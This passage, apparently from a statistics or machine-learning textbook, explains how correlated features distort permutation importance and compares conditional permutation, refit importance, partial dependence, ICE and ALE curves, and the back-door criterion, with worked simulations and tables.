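Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives it a variance of 1/12, and the noise is small. A model with the true coefficients would therefore give each feature a score of 2b²/12:

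| Features | Coefficient | Score in a model with the true coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to x₅ | 1 | 0.17 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.38 |

These scores do not depend on how the features are related. Hooker and Mentch ran two versions of the simulation, one in which all ten features were independent and one in which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest stayed independent. For each version, they repeatedly generated 2,000 cases, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

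When the features were independent, all three models gave the correct order, including the tie among x₁ to x₅. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, only the linear regression still gave the correct order. For the forest and the neural network, x₁ and x₂ ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅, even though all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. The forest's own out-of-bag score had the same problem as the score on the training data.

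In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and tried samples of 100 to 5,000 cases. The excess importance disappeared in the larger samples when the correlation was weak, but the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 cases when it was strong.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the main test with their own software in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). They also found inflated scores for the correlated pair in the random forest, but their neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. The network predicted new cases almost perfectly (R² of about 0.99, against 0.85 for the forest), so it had probably learned something close to the true linear formula. The result for forests therefore looks more dependable than the result for neural networks, which seems to vary with the network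 and its training.

### Predictions where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch attribute the inflation to extrapolation. Shuffling a feature breaks its connection with the other features as well as with the outcome. If a medical dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. The model returns predictions for them, but nothing in its training determined what those predictions should be.

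It is easier to see what a forest does with such cases in a simplified problem with two features, x₁ and x₂, that have a correlation of 0.9. Only x₁ affects the outcome: Y = x₁ + noise. The training cases lie in a narrow band along the diagonal of a square, where both features are low, both middling or both high. The shuffled cases fill the whole square, including the two corners that have no training cases.

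Suppose both features are 0.1 in some case, and shuffling changes x₂ to 0.9. The correct prediction is still 0.1, since x₂ has no effect. Each tree must place the case in one of its cells, and the cells that cover the empty corner extend into it from some part of the band. In some trees, that cell contains training cases with low values of both features, so the prediction stays about right. Other trees have split on x₂ as a substitute for x₁, and the cell contains training cases with higher values of both, so these trees predict a much higher outcome. This makes the forest's average prediction wrong, which raises its error and inflates x₂'s importance.

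Neural networks fail differently in this experiment. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, and the networks' predictions agreed along the diagonal but varied widely in the empty corners. This variation adds to the error after shuffling, which makes the feature look more important.

Extrapolation only partly explains why both x₁ and x₂ gain when they have equal effects. Strobl and colleagues showed in 2008 that the way trees choose their first splits also matters. At the first split, the algorithm judges each feature by itself, so a feature that is correlated with strong predictors looks strong too. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, give figures for a simulation with four closely correlated features, whose coefficients are 5, 5, 2 and 0. The feature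 with a coefficient of 0 has a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, while an independent feature with a coefficient of −5 has a correlation of only −0.36. The feature with no effect is therefore an excellent choice for a first split whenever the three features correlated with it are not among the candidates.

This advantage shrinks if the algorithm can choose among more features at each split. With eight candidates instead of one, the order of the importance scores came closer to that of the coefficients. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all the coefficients to zero, the correlated features had almost no excess importance. Correlation among features inflates their scores noticeably only if at least some of them help to predict the outcome.

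A linear regression is safe in these simulations because its formula is right everywhere, including where there are no data. It can become unsafe when product terms are added, because products of features can become very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220, although predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only about 84. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations, the importance fell to 0.72. Their random forest for the same data was much less affected. A forest's prediction is an average of training outcomes, so it can be wrong where there are no data but can't leave the range of the observed prices.

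Analysts can check their own forest for this problem. In *TRIP* (2025), Foote and Krizanc propose a test that measures how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases that share its cells. Some distance is normal even without extrapolation, so before training they add an artificial feature that is independent of everything else. They then compare the distances after shuffling a real feature with those after shuffling the artificial one. If the real feature's distances are larger than chance would explain, its permutation importance is suspect.

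In a simulation with 500 cases, eight features and a correlation of 0.75 between two of them, the test gave p-values of at most 0.0002 for the pair, while the typical p-value for the independent features was above 0.5. The test also detected two features that lie on a circle (the sine and cosine of the same angle), which have no linear correlation but determine each other almost completely. It did not clearly flag a group of features with correlations of 0.25, whose scores were only slightly inflated. Foote and Krizanc warn that the test loses power as the number of features grows, because in many dimensions all the distances become similar. In their simulations with up to 150 cases, this happened with far fewer features than the thousands in a typical gene dataset. The test diagnoses the problem but does not supply a better score.

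### When correlated features share credit

Gregorutti and colleagues seem to have found the opposite effect, in which correlation makes features look less important. They consider two features with variance 1, a correlation of c with each other, and the same covariance τ with the outcome. If all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the permutation importance of each feature in a correct model is

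2 (τ / (1 + c))²

With τ = 0.7, each feature scores 0.98 if the two are independent and 0.27 if their correlation is 0.9. Gregorutti and colleagues trained forests on simulated data, and the scores followed the same downward curve. They attribute this to the features carrying similar information, so the model can still use one when the other is shuffled.

The two results differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Hooker and Mentch keep each feature's coefficient at 1 and raise the correlation. Each feature then has a stronger association with the outcome, because it also reflects part of the other's effect. Gregorutti and colleagues keep the association with the outcome fixed instead. Raising the correlation then means that each feature must have a smaller coefficient, since the association now includes more of the other's effect. The coefficient is

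b = τ / (1 + c)

Substituting this into their formula gives 2b², the usual score for a linear model. So in a correct model, correlation by itself neither raises nor lowers permutation importance. The score falls in Gregorutti and colleagues' example because the coefficient falls, and it rises in Hooker and Mentch's example because the forest is incorrect, particularly in regions without data.

Both effects can occur in the same forest. Correlated features often give a model several equally good ways to predict, and a forest tends to use all of them. Suppose a dataset contains the same feature twice, and the model gives each copy half of the original coefficient. Because the score is proportional to the square of the coefficient, each copy gets a quarter of the original importance, and the two scores add up to only half of what the feature would have scored alone.

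The scores fall further in larger groups. With τ = 0.7 and correlations of 0.5, the formula gives each feature a score of 0.44 in a group of two and 0.03 in a group of ten. An analyst who discards every feature with a low score could throw away all ten, and with them much of the model's accuracy. Negative correlation raises the scores. If τ stays the same, a correlation of −0.5 gives each of two features four times the importance it would have if they were independent.

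Removing one feature can also change the ranking of the others. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated two features with a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent features with a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives 0.27 for each feature in the pair and 0.72 for each of the four, although the pair have the stronger individual associations. Dropping one of the pair and retraining the forest raises the other's score to 0.98, which ranks first. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend removing one feature at a time and recalculating the scores after each step. Another option is to shuffle a group of related features together, which preserves the relationships among them. Hooker and Mentch note that the importance of a pair cannot be calculated from the two separate scores.

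Features can also share importance when only one of them has an effect. The online course chapter *Causal Inference and Machine Learning* simulates 1,000 cases in which x₁ affects the outcome and x₂ does not, but x₂ consists mostly of x₁ (their correlation is about 0.92). A linear regression gives coefficients of 1.07 and −0.05, close to the true values of 1 and 0. A random forest divides the importance almost evenly between the two features. At many splits, x₂ is a nearly perfect substitute for x₁, and the outcome is too noisy for the trees to distinguish them reliably. The regression succeeds here because the true relation is linear and the dataset contains the real cause.

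Nicodemus and colleagues argue that the extra importance of correlated features is a bias for some purposes but not for others. In a genetic study, the markers near a disease-causing variant are often correlated with it, so high scores for these markers can help researchers find the right stretch of DNA, even if none of them is the variant itself. The same scores would mislead someone who wanted to know which marker to alter. To find out what one marker adds to the prediction beyond its neighbours, researchers would have to shuffle it only among people with similar neighbouring markers, or retrain the forest without it.

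## Importance alone and importance given the other variables

The simplest way to rank features is by how strongly each one correlates with the outcome, which requires no model. This ranks each feature on its own, without accounting for the others. Retraining a forest without a feature, or shuffling the feature only among similar cases, measures what it adds to the other features. The two approaches can produce very different rankings, and neither is always closer to the causal ranking.

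### Ranking features one at a time

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which divides the covariance of two variables by their standard deviations:

r = Cov(X, Y) / (SD(X) × SD(Y))

The Pearson correlation lies between −1 and 1, and equals −1 or 1 only if the points lie on a straight line. Its square is the share of the variance of Y that a straight line in X accounts for. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, with 1 for the smallest value, 2 for the next, and so on. It equals 1 whenever Y always rises with X, even along a curve. For example, if X takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while Y takes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.76.

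A univariate ranking, which considers one feature at a time, has some advantages. It doesn't depend on a model's settings, and adding another feature to the dataset leaves the existing scores unchanged. Correlated features also keep their full credit. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of floor area and number of rooms, which overlap as predictors of a house's price. Both are still useful, so an analyst who only wants to predict the price may see no reason to lower either score. If the features are independent and their effects are linear, ranking them by the size of their correlations with the outcome also gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their standardised regression coefficients.

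A feature can rank high by its own correlation with the outcome and still get a low importance score from a random forest. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, simulated 10,000 cases with eight features, all clearly correlated with the outcome. One feature, X, affects the outcome through another feature, D, and has a correlation of 0.92 with it, but a random forest gave X very little impurity importance. The only feature with a high score was H, which is an effect of the outcome and almost a copy of it. When Vowels removed H, the forest favoured D and one of the causes of X.

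Vowels recommends that researchers looking for promising variables use univariate measures, or methods that try to learn the causal graph from data. But a univariate ranking of these features also puts H first, with a correlation of 1.00, even though changing H would not affect the outcome.

Among univariate measures, Vowels prefers mutual information to correlation. Mutual information measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero only if the two are independent. For the earlier curve Y = x², with x spread evenly around zero, both correlations are about zero, but the mutual information is high.

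### Two switches and one lamp

There are relationships that no univariate measure can detect. Many staircases have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that a lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp |
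|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

The lamp is on half the time when switch 1 is up and half the time when it is down. The switch's position alone therefore gives no information about the lamp, and its correlation and mutual information with the lamp are both zero. The same is true of switch 2, but the two positions together determine whether the lamp is on. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or (XOR), and Raskutti and colleagues use it to show that a feature that is irrelevant on its own can be relevant given another feature.

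Scores that take the other switch into account do detect it. If 1 means on and 0 means off, a model with both switches makes no errors. Without switch 1, the best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Shuffling switch 1 instead gives the model the wrong value in half the cases. Each of those predictions is off by 1, so the mean squared error rises by 0.5.

These figures assume that the model has learned the pattern. A forest may not learn it, because neither switch on its own looks useful for a tree's first split. If a tree happens to split on one switch anyway, a split on the other then separates the cases perfectly. But with dozens of irrelevant features, the tree may split on those instead.

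### Shuffling only among similar cases

A feature can also be relevant alone but irrelevant given the others. Strobl and colleagues describe a study that found more deaths in hospitals with more complications after surgery. Hospitals that treat sicker patients have more of both, and the correlation disappeared once the researchers compared patients with similarly severe illness. If a model already includes severity, the complication rate adds little or nothing to its predictions of mortality.

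Conditional permutation importance measures this kind of addition by shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features do not predict. As before, X is the feature and W all the others. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) describes a version that works with any model. For a numerical feature, the steps are:

1. Train the model f on all the features and measure its error on new cases.
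2. Train a second model, g, to predict X from W.
3. Calculate each case's residual, x − g(w), which is the part of x that g does not predict.
4. Shuffle the residuals across cases, and add each one to the prediction g(w) of the case that receives it. This gives every case a new value, x̃.
5. Measure the error of f with x̃ in place of x, and subtract the original error.

If L is the error for one case, such as the squared error, the score is

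(1/n) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ, wᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, wᵢ))]

The new values fit the rest of each record, so the model has to extrapolate much less than after ordinary shuffling. For a yes/no feature, g predicts a probability and the analyst draws the new value from it, so men's records would still show no pregnancies. The method relies on g being good, and shuffling residuals also assumes that the spread of X around g(w) is the same for all values of W.

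Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation for forests in 2008. Their version uses the forest's own splits to divide the cases into groups and shuffles the feature's values within each group, so it needs no second model. Foote and Krizanc describe it as effective for up to about 500 cases but too slow for large datasets. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* presents a faster version with a threshold that sets how far the score takes the other features into account, so the score can be closer to a fully conditional one or to ordinary permutation importance.

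### Training again without the feature

Refit importance, also known as leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, removes the feature altogether. The analyst trains one model f on all the features and another, f₋, in the same way but without X. The score is the difference between their errors on new cases:

(1/n) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f₋(wᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, wᵢ))]

Retraining the model without a feature creates no artificial cases, but every feature requires a new model. Foote and Krizanc mention a gene dataset with 136 patients and 12,600 features, which would require training 12,601 models. Training is also partly random, so two forests can differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. Hooker and Mentch favour a variant that shuffles the feature's column and retrains the model on the shuffled data. The original and retrained models then have the same number of features, which makes them easier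 to compare statistically.

Hooker and Mentch tried this variant on records of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Temperature ranked high by the forest's usual permutation importance, but quite low when they shuffled temperature and retrained the forest, presumably because other features carried much of the same information. They warn that an analyst who kept only the top features by the usual score might have chosen temperature over year and made later analysis worse.

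Reyero Lobo and colleagues argued in 2025 that conditional permutation importance and refit importance are usually used to estimate the same property of the data. They proved that, with squared error and ideal models, refit importance is exactly half of conditional permutation importance. They were responding to some researchers' view that the two are incomparable, because the first is a measure of a single model and the second is a measure of how training responds to a missing feature.

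To see where the factor of two comes from, let V be the variance of the ideal predictions f(x, w) among cases with the same W, averaged over W. Without X, a model can at best give all cases with the same W their average prediction, so its squared error rises by V. Conditional shuffling instead gives each case the X of another case with the same W. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the error rises by 2V. In the switches example, the scores are 0.25 and 0.5. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) also treats the two methods as ways to estimate a single quantity.

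### All the scores on one example

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, and that only x₂ affects the outcome:

Y = x₂ + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a linear model, ordinary permutation importance is 2b² Var(x), as before. Hooker and Mentch show that the conditional and refit scores replace Var(x) with the variance that remains when the other features are known. Here this is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With the true function and ideal models, the scores are:

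| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Y | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| Ordinary permutation importance | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0.38 |
| Refit importance | 0 | 0.19 |

By correlation, the two features look almost equally important. The other three scores are all zero for x₁, but for x₂ they differ by a factor of more than ten. The refit score for x₂ is low because x₁ explains 81% of the variance of x₂. But if x₂ causes Y, raising x₂ by 1 still raises Y by 1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues discuss a correction by Verdinelli and Wasserman that divides the refit score by the variance of x₂ that x₁ does not explain. In this example it gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, which is the squared coefficient of x₂. The correction becomes unstable as the unexplained variance approaches zero.

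A fitted forest would usually give x₁ a positive permutation score too, because shuffling x₁ makes the forest extrapolate. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* argues that such a score is "not outright wrong", since there are different concepts of importance, but that it may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

Researchers also disagree about what ordinary permutation importance measures. Many say it measures marginal relevance, since the shuffling ignores the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for the ideal prediction function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is conditionally irrelevant, if the noise in the outcome is independent of the features. The table in the example supports their result, since x₁ has a correlation of 0.90 with Y but a score of zero. However, their proof does not cover a forest trained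 on limited data.

### Near-copies

Refit importance has its own weakness when two features are almost the same. If the correlation between x₁ and x₂ rises to 0.99, the refit importance of x₂ falls from 0.19 to 0.02, and at 0.999 it is 0.002.

Suppose x₂ is the dose of a drug a patient receives and x₁ is a nurse's record of that dose, with occasional mistakes. Only the dose affects the patient. Yet removing the dose barely reduces a model's accuracy, because the record replaces it, and removing the record doesn't reduce accuracy at all. If the outcome is noisy, both features' importance scores will be hard to distinguish from zero. Removing both features would raise the error by 1, the full variance of the dose. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing pairs of features together and retraining, the most reliable check they know of.

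Raskutti and colleagues consider the extreme case of two identical features and the prediction function

f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂

Each feature is conditionally irrelevant because the other already supplies its value. The function still uses both. For example, f(0, 0) is 0 and f(2, 0) is 1. Both features would have positive permutation importance and zero refit importance. These scores could not show which of the two, if either, is the cause.

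### Testing whether a score is really zero

Scores from real data are rarely exactly zero, so analysts need a way to tell a small true score from chance. One kind of test divides the average rise in error by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* proposed such a test in 2023. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) explains why these tests fail. If a feature is irrelevant, shuffling it or leaving it out hardly changes a good model's predictions. The rise in error and its variance then both shrink towards zero as the data grow, and the ratio used in the test need not follow a normal distribution.

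Other researchers have proposed several repairs. One calculates the errors of the two models on separate parts of the data, and another adds an extra term to the variance. Both make real effects harder to detect. Rank-based tests do not rely on the normal distribution, but they need data that the model has not seen, because a model does unusually well on the exact feature values it was trained on. Setting that data aside leaves fewer cases for training.

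The semi-knockoffs test avoids the split by never using the real values of X in the comparison. It creates two artificial versions of X, each a prediction plus shuffled residuals. The first prediction uses only the other features W, and the second also uses the outcome Y. If X is irrelevant given W, Y does not help predict X, so the two versions are equally good and the model's error is equally likely to be higher with either one. If X is relevant, the second version tends to be closer to the real values and to give smaller errors. A standard rank test then compares the two sets of errors. The paper proves that the test is valid for samples of any size if the two predictions of X are the best possible. For predictions estimated from data, the guarantees are weaker and rest partly on a conjecture.

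In one simulation with 300 cases and 50 features, the outcome depended only on one feature and noise. As in the example above, that feature was strongly correlated with an irrelevant one, here at about 0.9. The semi-knockoffs test was the most powerful of those compared when it used five shuffles per case instead of one. The corrected tests for refit and conditional permutation importance were too conservative to detect much.

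A small p-value from any of these tests is evidence only of conditional relevance. If a dataset's smoking record were incomplete, yellow fingertips would add information about gum disease and would be highly significant in a large enough study.

### When the kinds of irrelevance agree

Raskutti and colleagues work out when a feature that is irrelevant in one sense must also be irrelevant in another. Their most useful result for causal questions is that marginal and causal irrelevance coincide under random assignment. If a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, the treated and untreated groups do not differ systematically in anything that came before the treatment, so the observed distribution P(Y | X = x) is the same as P(Y | do(X = x)). This requires that the outcome recorded for each person is their outcome under the assigned treatment, and that every treatment under consideration has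 some chance of being assigned.

In a randomised trial, the univariate comparison has a causal meaning even when the conditional score does not. Suppose that a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. If a forest is trained on treatment and on blood pressure after treatment, knowing who received the drug adds nothing to the predictions, so the drug's ideal refit importance is zero even though it prevents strokes.

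Even with random assignment, "causally irrelevant" has a narrow meaning here, because the definition compares whole populations. If someone sets switch 1 to "up" on every staircase while the positions of switch 2 stay random, half the lamps will be on. Setting it to "down" gives the same result. Switch 1 is therefore causally irrelevant by this definition, even though flipping it changes every lamp.

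The other results need different assumptions:

- Conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance if the feature is independent of all the others. The reverse does not hold, as the switches show.
- Conditional irrelevance and irrelevance for predictive risk coincide if the type of model can represent the true relationship, and if the measure of error assesses the whole predicted distribution of Y. Squared error assesses only the average, so it misses a feature that affects only how widely Y varies.
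- Conditional irrelevance and irrelevance to the function coincide if the features determine the outcome exactly through that function, without noise, and no feature is determined by the others. There are also some technical conditions on smoothness. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reach a similar result that allows for noise, as long as it is independent of the features.

A variable's refit importance depends on the type of model, even in simple cases. If x₂ = x₁² and Y = x₂, then x₂ contains no information beyond x₁. But a linear regression on x₁ alone cannot capture the curve, whereas a forest could approximate it. So x₂ would have high refit importance in the regression and almost none in a well-trained forest.

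### Ten simulated datasets

Raskutti and colleagues simulated data in ten ways to see how these differences affect actual scores. Each dataset had 50, 500 or 5,000 cases and 18 features, of which 12 were pure noise and six had a designed role. The researchers calculated what share of each method's total importance went to features irrelevant in each sense. For methods that examine a prediction function, including permutation importance, they used the true function instead of a fitted model, which removed the errors a forest would have made.

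Two of the designs show why neither correlation nor conditional importance reliably identifies causes. In the first, every feature that affected the outcome had a closely correlated proxy with no effect. Correlation gave importance to the proxies. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial copy built to be conditionally irrelevant, gave the proxies little importance and separated them from the features that affected the outcome better as the sample grew. In the second design, the features formed causal chains of three, and only the last feature in each chain affected the outcome directly. The earlier features were causes, but conditionally irrelevant. Correlation gave them high importance, which is correct for the causal question, while a perfect measure of conditional relevance would have given them zero.

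In a third design, an unobserved common cause produced all of the association between the six features and the outcome. The features were relevant in every sense except the causal one, so even a score that measured noncausal relevance perfectly would have given them importance, although none of them affected the outcome.

Refit importance also performed poorly for practical reasons. When the features came in redundant pairs, it scored each of the six so low that they could not be told apart from the noise features, whose scores were random. Permutation importance gave both members of each pair high scores, which is correct for the function because it uses both. In designs like the two switches, refit importance should in theory have found the features, but the boosted trees trained for it did not learn the interactions well enough. Permutation importance found the features, though it had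 the advantage of using the true function.

Raskutti and colleagues also trained a random forest to distinguish two types of tumour in 461 samples, using 300 molecular features. The features were strongly correlated, typically at 0.72 with their closest neighbour. Correlation and refit importance spread their scores over many features, while other methods concentrated theirs on a few, which differed from method to method. The forest's predictions changed sharply with the level of one protein, beta-catenin, but knockoffs did not detect that it added anything to the other features. Knockoffs gave a high rank to one microRNA, a small molecule that regulates genes, although the forest's average prediction barely changed with it.

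## Effect curves and the conditions for reading them causally

Effect curves plot a model's predictions against the values of a feature, showing where the predictions rise or fall. The most common kind, partial dependence, has the same formula as a standard method for estimating causal effects. Whether it shows a causal effect depends on which other features are in the model and how they are related.

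### Partial dependence and individual curves

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in 2001. As before, x is a value of the feature under study and w stands for the values of all the other features. The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, usually covering its observed range.
2. For one grid value x, overwrite the feature with x in all n cases and leave the other features as recorded.
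3. Run the model on the altered cases and average the n predictions.
4. Repeat for every grid value and plot the averages.

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, wᵢ)

In the earlier two-tree forest, with x₂ below 5 in half the cases, the partial dependence on x₁ is 11 when x₁ is below 3, 14.5 when it is between 3 and 6, and 17.5 when it is 6 or more. If the prediction function is a curve in one feature plus any function of the other features, the partial dependence on that feature is the same curve, shifted by a constant.

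Like an average marginal effect, this average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, therefore proposed plotting a separate curve for each case, which they called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, wᵢ)

These are the same predictions as in step 3, before averaging, so the partial dependence curve is the average of the individual curves. In one of their simulations, Y falls by 5 for each unit increase in x₂ when x₃ is negative, as it is in about half of the 1,000 cases, and rises by 5 otherwise. They trained boosted trees on the data. The partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat, which suggests that x₂ hardly matters, but the individual curves formed two groups of steep lines, one rising and one falling.

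Individual curves start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore subtract each curve's value at the lowest x, so that all the curves start at zero. When they did this for house age in a random forest for the Boston housing data, the partial dependence curve was almost flat, but the individual curves diverged. They mostly rose in areas where houses had more rooms than the median and fell in the others. If the curves had been parallel, the model would have had no interaction between age and the other features. With thousands of cases, however, the curves cover one another, and *VINE* (2019) notes that they share the other weaknesses of partial dependence.

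### Curves for correlated features

The main weakness of partial dependence is extrapolation, as with shuffling. Step 2 combines every grid value with every case, which produces some combinations that never occur. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, generated 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal and Y = x₁ + x₂², then trained a regression tree on them. Near x₁ = 0.2, the partial dependence curve was much too high because it included predictions for cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, where the tree had no data and badly overestimated Y.

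One way to avoid such combinations is to average the predictions only over cases whose recorded x₁ is close to the value being plotted. Apley calls the result a marginal plot. It needs no extrapolation, but it mixes the effects of correlated features. In the example, cases with a higher x₁ also have a higher x₂, so the curve for x₁ rises roughly like x₁ + x₁², although x₁ enters the function only as a linear term.

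Apley's solution is accumulated local effects (ALE), which uses nearby cases but averages changes in their predictions instead of the predictions themselves:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals that contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, make one prediction with the feature at the interval's upper edge and one with it at the lower edge. Leave the case's other features alone.
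3. Subtract the second prediction from the first, and average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the cases is zero.

If interval k runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and contains nₖ cases, the formula is

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, wᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, wᵢ)] − constant

The first sum covers the intervals up to x, and the second covers the cases in each interval. Because both predictions in a pair use the same w, anything w adds to both cancels out. The analyst chooses the number of intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which applies the method to a survival model, uses 20.

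The forest of two trees shows how the three curves differ. Suppose x₁ is spread evenly from 0 to 8, and x₂ is below 5 exactly when x₁ is below 4. To make the curves easier to compare, the ALE column starts at 11 instead of averaging zero.

| x₁ | Partial dependence | Marginal plot | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 to 4 | 14.5 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 to 6 | 14.5 | 16 | 13 |
| 6 to 8 | 17.5 | 19 | 16 |

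The marginal plot jumps by 3 at x₁ = 4 because x₂ changes there, although neither tree has a cut on x₁ at that point. Partial dependence has no such jump, but it relies on predictions for combinations like x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 2, which no training case has. ALE adds the change of 2 at the first cut, measured in cases with a low x₂, to the change of 3 at the second, measured in cases with a high x₂. An ALE curve is therefore reliable mainly for showing how the prediction changes over small steps in x₁. Its total rise combines changes from different cases and may not describe any single case.

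Apley repeated the experiment with 50 neural networks, each trained on a new noisy dataset. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their ALE curves were all close to the true effects, but many of their partial dependence curves were far off. Partial dependence can be wrong even when a network is accurate on typical new cases, because it also uses predictions for unusual ones. ALE also needs fewer predictions. It takes 2n however many intervals there are, while partial dependence takes n for every grid value, or 25 times as many as ALE with 50 grid values.

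The partial dependence and ALE curves can differ even when the model is right everywhere. If f = x₁x₂ and both features have mean zero and are strongly positively correlated, the partial dependence on x₁ is flat because x₂ averages zero. The ALE curve is U-shaped. When x₁ is low, x₂ is mostly negative, so raising x₁ lowers the prediction. When x₁ is high, x₂ is mostly positive, so raising x₁ increases it. Apley considers neither curve clearly more meaningful here and recommends plotting the two features together.

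### An importance score from ALE curves

In December 2025, Zhu and Apley turned ALE into an importance score. The simplest version is the variance of the curve over the observed cases:

(1/n) Σᵢ ALE(xᵢ)²

The ALE curve in the table above has an average of 13, and its variance, 3.75, is the score of x₁. In a linear model, correlation between the features does not change this score, so unlike refit importance, it does not shrink when features are near-copies of each other.

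This version misses interactions that cancel out on average. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, half the slopes for x₂ are −5 and half are +5, so the true function's ALE curve is flat and the score is zero. Zhu and Apley's second version keeps the individual differences from step 3 separate and joins them end to end, one from each interval, into many curves. The score is the variance over all cases and curves. For the simulation's true function, some curves would rise by 5 per unit and others would fall by 5, giving a score of 25 Var(x₂), or about 8.3.

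The result depends on which differences are joined together. Joining the largest differences from every interval, then the second largest, and so on, is simple, but it exaggerates the random roughness of a forest's predictions. Zhu and Apley's preferred method joins differences from cases with similar values of the other features. They tested it on 10,000 simulated cases in which x₁, x₂ and x₃ each had a separate effect of equal size, x₁ and x₂ also interacted, and x₄ had no effect. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ was 0.9. By their reasoning, x₁ and x₂ should tie for first place. For a random forest, the scores were as follows (as square roots, which puts them in the units of the prediction):

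| Feature | ALE, average curve | ALE, joined curves | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.21 | 1.69 | 2.29 |
| x₂ | 1.19 | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| x₃ | 1.22 | 1.24 | 2.01 |
| x₄ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Permutation importance ranked x₃ above x₂, and impurity importance scored x₃ about twice as high as either of the others. The ALE scores were also similar for a neural network and boosted trees, but the permutation ranking changed with the model. The comparison assumes that importance should follow the terms of the formula. Someone who wants to know how much accuracy a model would lose without x₂ needs a different score.

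Comparing the two ALE versions also reveals interactions. In Zhu and Apley's neural network for hourly bicycle rentals, the working-day feature had little importance by its average curve (0.09) but the second-highest importance by the joined curves (0.56). The scores differed because the feature interacted with the hour, with rentals peaking at rush hour only on working days. On a laptop, the joined-curve score took about three seconds per feature, compared with up to a minute for permutation importance with 50 shuffles.

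Zhu and Apley warn against reading these scores as causal effects, using scurvy as an example. Sailors who ate citrus fruit avoided the disease, so a model would give citrus a high score. But boiled citrus juice did not protect them. The protection came from vitamin C, which boiling destroys and the model did not include.

### The back-door criterion

Zhao and Hastie noticed that partial dependence has the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, which Pearl published in 1993:

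E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, W = w] × P(W = w)

The sum covers all values w of the other features. The left side is the average outcome under the intervention. The right side is the average outcome among cases with given values of x and w, weighted by how common each w is in the whole population. A good model's prediction f(x, w) estimates the average outcome for each x and w, and averaging over all the cases supplies the weights. In the kidney stone example, partial dependence would give the reweighted success rates for a model that predicts success from treatment and stone size.

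Anyone can compute the right side, but it equals the left side only under certain conditions. The back-door criterion is a test of whether a set of variables W is suitable, given a causal graph. It has two parts:

- W contains no effect of X, whether direct or through other variables.
- W blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

A path is any route along the arrows of the graph, ignoring their direction, and a back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into X. A path is blocked if W contains a variable on it that is not a collider there. It is also blocked if it has a collider and W contains neither the collider nor any of its effects.

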